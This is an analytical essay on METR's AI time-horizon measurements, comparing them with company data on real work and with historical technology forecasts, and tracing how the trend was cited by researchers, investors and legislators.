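Real work often has unclear goals, too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR's software tasks come with a criterion of success, so they don't test how well a model works when the goal is unclear.

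Many jobs also involve predicting what other people will do. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found agents significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. METR based this partly on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. By contrast, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take a person weeks.

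How useful a 50% horizon is depends on whether someone checks the results. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. Researchers who review every result can keep the good ones, so the system is enormously useful to them. A company that sends the results straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, so it can't use the system.

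Checking a model's work also takes time. Suppose a model succeeds at half of a set of four-hour tasks, and a person checks each result and redoes the failures. If a check takes one hour, the average task takes three hours of human work instead of four. If a check takes two hours, the model saves no time. A program can check METR's tasks with almost no human effort, but someone who reviews a legal argument or a research plan may have to redo much of the thinking.

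Dividing a job into shorter tasks doesn't avoid these problems, because each step depends on the others, and someone has to know which step comes next and which one caused a failure. Ho points out that any job consists of one-second steps, so if we ignored these dependencies, an AI that could do every one-second task would seem able to automate the whole economy.

### Horizons outside software

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work, so a horizon measured in one domain can be misleading about others. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days at chess, but those horizons were no guide to the programs' ability to do office work. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative.

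METR's 2025 study of other domains found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. On OSWorld, a computer-use test Ho describes, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems in spring 2025 scored a little over 40%. Physical work was even harder relative to its length. Thomas Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

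A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. If horizons in both domains doubled every seven months, computer use would trail software by three to four years. METR found that computer use was improving at a rate similar to software, but self-driving was improving much more slowly, at less than one doubling a year, so the slope of the software trend does not apply to every domain.

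Mertens and colleagues (2026) at MIT studied a much wider range of work. They gave language models more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and people who worked in those occupations made more than 17,000 evaluations of the results. How long a task took people only weakly predicted whether a model could do it. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts the MIT work with METR's evidence of rapid surges, in which models go from almost never to almost always succeeding within a few years. On the MIT tasks, models improved more gradually, and on tasks of all lengths at once.

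Models did at least as well on these tasks as on METR's, so ordinary work is not always harder for AI than a benchmark. In the second quarter of 2024, models completed about half of the tasks that took people three to four hours, while the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o on METR's tasks was about five minutes. By the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on the three-to-four-hour tasks had risen to about 65%. Scoring probably explains much of the difference from METR's results, since a result counted as a success if its quality was minimally sufficient.

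A time horizon means little when task length predicts success so poorly. Going from 50% to 65% raises the log-odds of success by 0.62. That improvement multiplies the 50% horizon by 1.8 if each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.7, as in the earlier worked example, but by 73 if each doubling lowers them by only 0.1. Extrapolating the success rate itself makes more sense for work of this kind. Mertens and colleagues did so and projected average success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029.

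### Messier tasks and human graders

In its original study, METR also measured how realism affects performance on software tasks by rating its longer tasks on 16 features that often make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the model is working or a result that a program can't fully score. The average task had about three of these features. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8%.

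Success rates on the messier half of the tasks nevertheless rose about as fast over time as those on the cleaner half. This is some of the best evidence that messiness lowers the trend line without changing its slope, but the tasks were only mildly messy. None had more than 8 of the messiness features, whereas METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Stricter grading has a similar effect. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but reviewers judged none of it ready to use as it was. Some changes lacked adequate tests or documentation, and others were poorly written. The model is old, so the result doesn't indicate current success rates, but it shows that a model's code can pass every automatic test and still need more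 work from a person.

Some of the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

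Both statements can be true, because a design can be good enough to pass and still not be worth running. The number of useful designs stays at zero until models cross a threshold, so it can't show how quickly they are approaching it. The change from clearly below the bar to borderline above it does show improvement, but two verdicts a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

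### Naam's comparison with company data

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish data on how well their agents did the work employees gave them. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, compared these data with METR's trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026). He had already written sceptically about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

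His OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), and his Google data come from the model card, a technical description that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. From each he took the length of internal tasks that the company's agents completed 80% of the time.

To compare them with METR's plot, Naam needed time horizons for the same models. He estimated these from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which have risen in step with the logarithm of the time horizon. Naam made one comparison with the companies' own models and another with the best model available on 1 September. He also compared the company data with the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario:

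| Predicted 80% horizon | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of the company's own models | 33 | 41 |
| From the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row's prediction was 26.7 hours. Dividing it by the ratios gives an internal horizon of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row is based on the same internal figures, METR's method would have given the companies' own models horizons of a little over six hours.

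Naam also claims that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He concludes that the best-known charts badly mislead readers about AI's present abilities and their future growth.

The twelve-minute figure and OpenAI's own account of its progress can both be accurate, though they are hard to reconcile at first. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". This system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a system that sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail more than a fifth of 15-minute tasks. The announcement also concerned well-defined tasks, while OpenAI's internal data cover whatever employees asked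 for.

Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single horizon averages over these differences. Engineers can usually test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, so the divide is not simply between verifiable work and judgement.

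### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Only a large error in the conversion would remove the 33-fold gap, which is five doublings of the horizon. At about three and a half ECI points per doubling, the gap is nearly 18 points, or 15 months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

However, the conversion seems to be wrong for the best models. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about 42 minutes. Reaching 26.7 hours by 1 September would have taken more than five doublings in about nine months, or one every 53 days. That is twice as fast as METR's reported pace for 50% horizons, and 80% horizons had been growing more slowly. At one doubling every 110 days, Opus 4.5's 42 minutes would have grown to about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, not 133 times.

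The ratio of 33 is better supported. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that take a person a working week. If this is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is four to seven times shorter, as with earlier models, then the 80% horizon is between 6 and 10 hours. That is 29 to 50 times OpenAI's internal horizon.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead wouldn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with that company's own work. A better Anthropic model would presumably have both a higher ECI score and a longer internal horizon. Anthropic would be an exception only if its models were much more useful at work than other companies' models with the same test scores. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that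 expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants all AI companies to publish data like OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR corrects or removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but an employee may ask an agent for something nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong. If such requests make up 10% of the total, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If they make up 20%, it can't exceed 80%.

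The effect on the horizon depends on how quickly success falls with task length. With a slope of 0.4, roughly that of Opus 4.5, leaving out the impossible tasks would lengthen the measured horizons by these factors:

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 11 | 1.9 |

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI would fall to 3. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible, so an 80% horizon is an unreliable basis for the comparison.

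A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their internal 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is 15 to 20 times as long. Even if 15% of the tasks were impossible, a gap of roughly tenfold would remain. This estimate is rough because it combines press reports about slightly different sets of models, but it supports Naam's claim that OpenAI's agents are much less capable in everyday research than METR's plot suggests. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

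### A lower line or a shallower one

A forecast depends on whether real work only has a shorter horizon than METR's tasks or also has a longer doubling time. If the horizon for real work is a fixed fraction of METR's, a trend plot has the right slope, but every date it predicts is too early by the same amount. If METR's horizon is 33 times as long, the difference is five doublings, or 18 months at 110 days each. Ignoring that delay would be a serious error in a forecast for 2027 but would hardly change one for 2040.

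A longer doubling time has a much larger effect. Starting from OpenAI's 12 minutes on 1 September 2026, the 80% horizon for real work would reach the following lengths on these dates:

| Doubling time | One working day (8 hours) | One working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | April 2028 | August 2029 |
| 196 days | July 2029 | November 2031 |
| 365 days | December 2031 | May 2036 |

In the comments on Ho's 2025 article, Kwa predicted that tasks closer to economic output would be harder for AI by a constant factor, but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement. Results on METR's messier tasks and on computer use support Kwa's prediction, while self-driving supports the other commenter's.

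Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers only about four months. On METR's trend of one doubling every 110 days, the horizon would slightly more than double in that time. A modest change in the mix of tasks could hide such an increase, and the mix probably did change. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If employees give better agents harder problems, the success rate at each task length can stay flat while the agents improve. With a slope of 0.4, tasks hard enough to lower the log-odds of success by 0.4 would halve the measured horizon, cancelling almost all of the expected growth.

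One way to avoid this problem is to keep the task fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This result is much closer to a claim about research than a time horizon is, because it measures people and AI working together. But the task had an easily measured goal, running time, so the pilot can't show whether Fable 5 helps as much with choosing what to research.

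According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. A plausible reason for the shortfall is that much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best on tasks whose results can be checked. Someone who chooses a research direction may not learn for years whether it was a good choice, so companies have far less to train on for such work.

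The gap in hours can grow even if both kinds of work improve at the same rate. Suppose the horizon is 4 hours for verifiable tasks and 12 minutes for open-ended ones, and both grow tenfold. The difference widens from under 4 hours to 38, but the ratio is still 20 to 1. At a constant doubling time, open-ended work lags by the same amount of calendar time as before, and the lag lengthens only if the ratio grows. Nobody has yet measured open-ended work consistently enough to tell whether the ratio is growing, though the improvement in evaluation design shows that models are improving at some open-ended work.

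Even an accurate time horizon for a particular job would not show when AI would take it over. Ho notes that automating tasks has historically required a lot of reorganization, partly because so much work depends on context. Employers would also have to give the AI the right information and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

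## How past trend forecasts turned out

AI trend plots are too new to have much of a record as forecasts. Trends in other technologies go back much further, and two studies have tested how well extending them would have predicted later results.

### Sixty technologies, forecast from their own past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the yearly costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a curve to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with the later costs. This is a stricter test than checking how well a curve fits, because the later data cannot influence the curve.

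Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas for forecasting cost. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced. Wright's law forecast best, but by a small margin. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

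The two laws nearly tied because production of almost every technology had grown exponentially, so the date and total production gave nearly the same information. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law erred, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasts based on the date and those based on computing power will likewise tend to agree until the growth of computing power changes.

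Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in such forecasts should be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate in this model, so costs do not tend to return to the old trend line after a shock. The forecaster estimates the drift from past data and extends it from the latest point.

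Let K be the typical size of one year's shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of yearly changes in the data. The expected squared error is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks and grows in proportion to the distance. The second comes from misjudging the slope, so it grows with the square of the distance and shrinks as data accumulate. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Taking the square root gives the typical error, here in multiples of one year's shock:

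| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | Slope known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

With only a few points, the errors are even larger because the forecaster also has to estimate K. The slope estimate depends only on the first and last points, so an unusual starting year distorts the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, each made from six data points and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because unusually fast or slow years tended to follow one another. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but at the longest distances progress was slightly slower than forecast. Using more history improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly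 changes, the most they tried.

Farmer and Lafond's work gives a rough check on the forecast that Kwa and colleagues at METR made in March 2025, which used six years of data to look a little over four years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and they fitted this relationship in two ways. Time horizons were growing somewhat faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data. If both fits still hold at that speed, an 80% interval for the arrival of month-long tasks should be between three and a half and five and a half years wide. Kwa and colleagues' interval was about two years wide, but it left out the chance of a change in the trend. The comparison is loose because Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than task lengths, and AI may be steadier than most technologies.

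Both datasets probably make extrapolation look better than it is. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find but required at least ten consecutive years of it, which excludes any technology that companies abandoned after five. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose full series showed no significant improvement. A forecaster partway through the series could not have known which ones to remove. Farmer and Lafond report, however, that leaving out various technologies made little difference to their basic results.

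One of the 13 was nuclear electricity in the United States, which became more expensive. Experts also forecast its cost badly, with estimates that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

### Solar power and birth rates

Official forecasters have also been wrong because they expected a trend to stop. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two well-known cases. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off from about the date of publication, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but in many countries they kept falling. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, but the rates in Chile and Colombia were still falling.

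The agency presents its projections as scenarios that assume particular government policies, which is a partial defence. But policies kept changing in solar's favour, and readers who treated the scenarios as forecasts would have been wrong year after year.

These cases are not a fair sample, because Scott Alexander selected them for a "Hall Of Fame" of people who had wrongly predicted an S-curve, with the failed fit to METR's data in first place. Someone could make an equally good list of failed extrapolations from the airspeed record, which Alexander also discusses, and the growth of training compute after 2018. Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because ten editions of an outlook that make the same assumption are closer to one mistake than to ten.

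The cases of solar power and birth rates show that a forecaster needs a reason to predict that a trend will bend now, but they don't show how often a trend is about to bend. Estimating how often trends continue requires choosing cases without looking at their outcomes. Farmer and Lafond came closer to doing this, and found no general tendency for progress to exceed its trend.

### Forecasts of time horizons

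Cotra's January 2026 forecast is unusually easy to score because she gave a range as well as a median. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. METR estimated that 19 tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to over 100 hours, assuming METR could still measure it.

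By November, the best models could reportedly complete tasks that take a working week, or about 40 hours. That is near the top of her January range, with some weeks left in the year. Her median was too low by a factor of 1.7, or about 80 days of progress at the reported pace. The March guess may be too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in early October and doubles every 110 days, it will be about 70 hours at the end of December. However, METR has changed its tasks since January, so neither forecast can be scored exactly.

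In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, used METR's plot to predict specific AI abilities. He expected models to be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. He also expected at least one model to match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026, and models to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

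The best horizon on the plot at the time was GPT-5's, at a little over two hours. Eight hours was 1.8 doublings away, which takes until late August 2026 at seven months per doubling and until March at four. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, although the bottom of its confidence interval was only 5.3. On the 50% horizon, then, Schrittwieser was right and slightly cautious. At 80% success, the best models were still at about three hours in April, so anyone who wanted a day's work done reliably would call the same prediction a miss. (Neither figure shows how long a model can work on its own.)

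His prediction about experts is harder to judge because he did not say how many industries count as "many" or how to test whether a model matches an expert. Models outperform specialists on some difficult tests, yet OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that its employees gave them. The last prediction is not due until the end of 2027.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

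The *AI 2027* scenario included enough numerical predictions to compare its pace with actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event two years into the scenario would take about three years to arrive.

The 65% is an average of very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

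The averaging method also mattered. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and compute. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had removed some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. They also acknowledged some misses that the average does not capture. For example, in the scenario China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign that it had.

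Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the speed-up that AI gave to research had been one of the measures furthest behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. The November figure rests on uncertain estimates of a single company's progress, but it shows the danger of using a record of past progress as a forecast. Assuming that reality would stay at 65% of the scenario's pace meant extrapolating from less than a year of data.

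### Lines and judgement

Forecasts for 2025 were better than later talk of general surprise suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people in a survey that began in late 2024. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
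|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed on Cybench partly because they relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend. For revenue, many did extend a trend, expecting growth of two- to threefold a year, but their forecasts were still far too low. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Even from the correct total of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have reached only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

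Forecasts for 2026 were more consistently too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Their accuracy is hard to interpret because they had seen unreleased models and would have had commercial reasons for optimism even if progress had been slow.

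Time horizons allow a direct comparison between human forecasts and the two obvious trend lines. The first row below starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours in November 2025, and the second from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Human forecasts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 18 hours | 48 hours | Cotra: 24 hours | About 40 hours by autumn |
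| 80% success | 2.2 hours | 11 hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April |

In both rows, people chose a value between the long-run and recent trend lines. Todd explains that he often chose the halfway point because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. This was a reasonable hedge, and it was more accurate than the long-run line but, at least for the 50% horizon, less accurate than the recent one. The 80% horizon had been growing more slowly until late 2025, but it reached 3 hours almost exactly on the date implied by a four-month doubling time.

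Whether extrapolation beat judgement depends on which trend line a forecaster would have drawn at the time. A forecaster relying on Farmer and Lafond's finding that more history gives better forecasts would have favoured the seven-month line, which did worst. The four-month line is easy to pick now that the results are known.

The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of period. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The two steps are roughly equal in log-odds, which METR also uses in fitting its curves. Scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, and extending that rise as a straight line in log-odds gives about 90% for September 2026, whereas a straight line in percentages gives less than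 70%.

This apparent success of extrapolating on the right scale depends on the starting point. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath. Extrapolating from that score instead of 2% would have given a forecast of about 55%.

Some of the most important developments had no trend to extrapolate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Scores on problems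 with known answers were rising quickly, but Todd had expected a larger gap between solving those and having new ideas.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people who extrapolated scores on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Robert de Neufville, who works for an AI forecasting company, still doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he writes that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, and that he had changed his mind.

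The extrapolators seem to have been about right, but they would have been wrong had they extrapolated another series. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of AI systems against professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team's score relative to the professionals fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20 by the second quarter of 2025. Extrapolating from those results would have predicted a widening gap. The score then rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, too close to zero to show that the professionals were ahead. Each season uses new questions, which makes the series noisy, but a forecaster in mid-2025 would have had to choose between two plots with opposite trends.

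Broader scorecards are harder to compare with trend lines. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It does not compare these results with those of a simple extrapolation. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as of mid-2026: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which he did not get by extending a trend line.

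### One fast period, scored many times

All these AI forecasts cover about two years, and most of them concern the same few companies. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who underestimated that one development would have been wrong about all three. Ten such errors are much weaker evidence than errors about ten unrelated technologies. Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies partly because progress in one, such as solar panels, had little to do with progress in another, such as polystyrene.

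Whether a forecast was accurate also depends on the tasks. A forecaster writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had expected 50% time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software engineering (SWE) tasks as on METR's suite, but finds that they are about 20 times as long. A perfect forecast of METR's plot could still have greatly underestimated what agents could do on these tasks. But agents do worse than METR's plot suggests on the tasks that employees give them, so the same forecast would have been far too high there.

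Forecasts of a year or so are also a weak test of the slope, because a trend line can do well for a year even if an error in its slope would make it badly wrong over a decade. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, with six years of data, misjudging the slope accounts for about 14% of the expected squared error one year ahead, 40% four years ahead, and over 60% ten years ahead.

METR's original forecast is the longest one from its plot that is close to being settled. Its range of dates for when models would reach month-long software tasks began in late 2028. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, models will reach that length about a year and a half before that range begins.

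## How the plots shape expectations

People began using METR's trend in talks, investment cases and policy papers long before anyone could check its forecasts. Many left out the conditions needed to interpret the trend.

### From research paper to Senate floor

METR released its plot on 19 March 2025. On 8 April, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, cited it at the TED conference. In the talk, published as *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), he said that researchers had measured the duration of the tasks AI could complete, and that it was doubling every seven months. He didn't mention that these were mostly software tasks, that "duration" meant the time a person would need, or that "complete" meant succeeding half the time.

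In another talk that year, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio explained the logarithmic axis and extended the line to "human level in five years", adding that the plot covered one family of tasks. Five years at that pace is 8.6 doublings. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the longest horizon on METR's plot at its release, that leads to tasks of a little over two working months, completed with a 50% success rate. The plot alone doesn't support the further judgement that this is human level.

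The trend reached a much larger audience through *AI 2027*. The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's benchmark as the main input to the scenario's timelines forecast, which millions of people, including the US Vice President, have read, watched or heard. The post criticizes such forecasts for spreading "largely unwarranted confidence".

Investors used the plot too. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, quotes a January 2026 article by two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. The partners called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on. They extrapolated that agents would work "reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a full day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century. The date for a full day depends on what "reliably" means. At 80% success,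 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 42 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would give eight hours in December 2027, which fits Sequoia's date. At 50% success, METR's estimate for the best model passed eight hours in February 2026, a month after the article.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, handled the trend carefully. It gave the 80% horizon for software engineering as 30 minutes of a human expert's time. If that kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete hours-long software projects by 2027–2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade. It added that the test tasks lack the messiness of real work. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* turned this into tasks "lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030", and called it the scenario in which AI becomes a real threat to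 jobs. The article kept the report's statement that AI can't yet reliably automate long or complex tasks.

On 25 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders cited METR in the US Senate. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he said that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and he repeated the word "doubling". He ended the speech by promising a bill to ban new AI data centres until democracy had "a chance to catch up".

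All these versions kept the doubling, but most dropped at least one of the qualifications:

| Retelling | Software tasks? | Length in human time? | Success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, TED talk | No | No | No |
| Bengio, later talk | "A particular family of tasks" | Yes | No |
| Sequoia | No | Yes | "Reliably" |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Irish Examiner | Yes | No | No |
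| Sanders, in the Congressional Record | No | No | No |

Leaving out the success rate and the kind of task makes AI look more capable than METR found it to be. But most of these people also made progress look slower than it was by repeating the seven-month doubling time after the trend had steepened. A month before Sanders spoke, METR had put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, about two months after the safety report had projected hours-long projects for 2027–2028.

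### Advocates and the Keeling curve

Fithian and his co-author Nguyen credit the plot with helping to spur calls for a slowdown in AI development, including those of Bengio and Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. The plot can only partly explain Bengio's call, because he had already held that position for two years when the plot gave him new evidence for it. He said in his TED talk that ChatGPT had alarmed him in January 2023, and that two months later he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months.

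METR's trend was one of many arguments in Sanders' speech, which also cited company spending, executives' predictions about jobs and a warning from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In September, he announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and again demanded a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nobody has shown that he would have acted differently without the plot.

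Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI evaluation at the research organisation Transluce, hopes such plots will guide policy more directly. In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, he compares METR's time horizons to the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide kept at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. That curve showed governments where the climate was heading, and Steinhardt thinks time horizons could show them where AI is heading. This matters because agents that work unsupervised on week-long tasks pose different problems from agents that can handle only tasks lasting minutes. He also values Epoch AI's compute trends because they help regulators estimate how soon models will cross legal thresholds defined by training compute.

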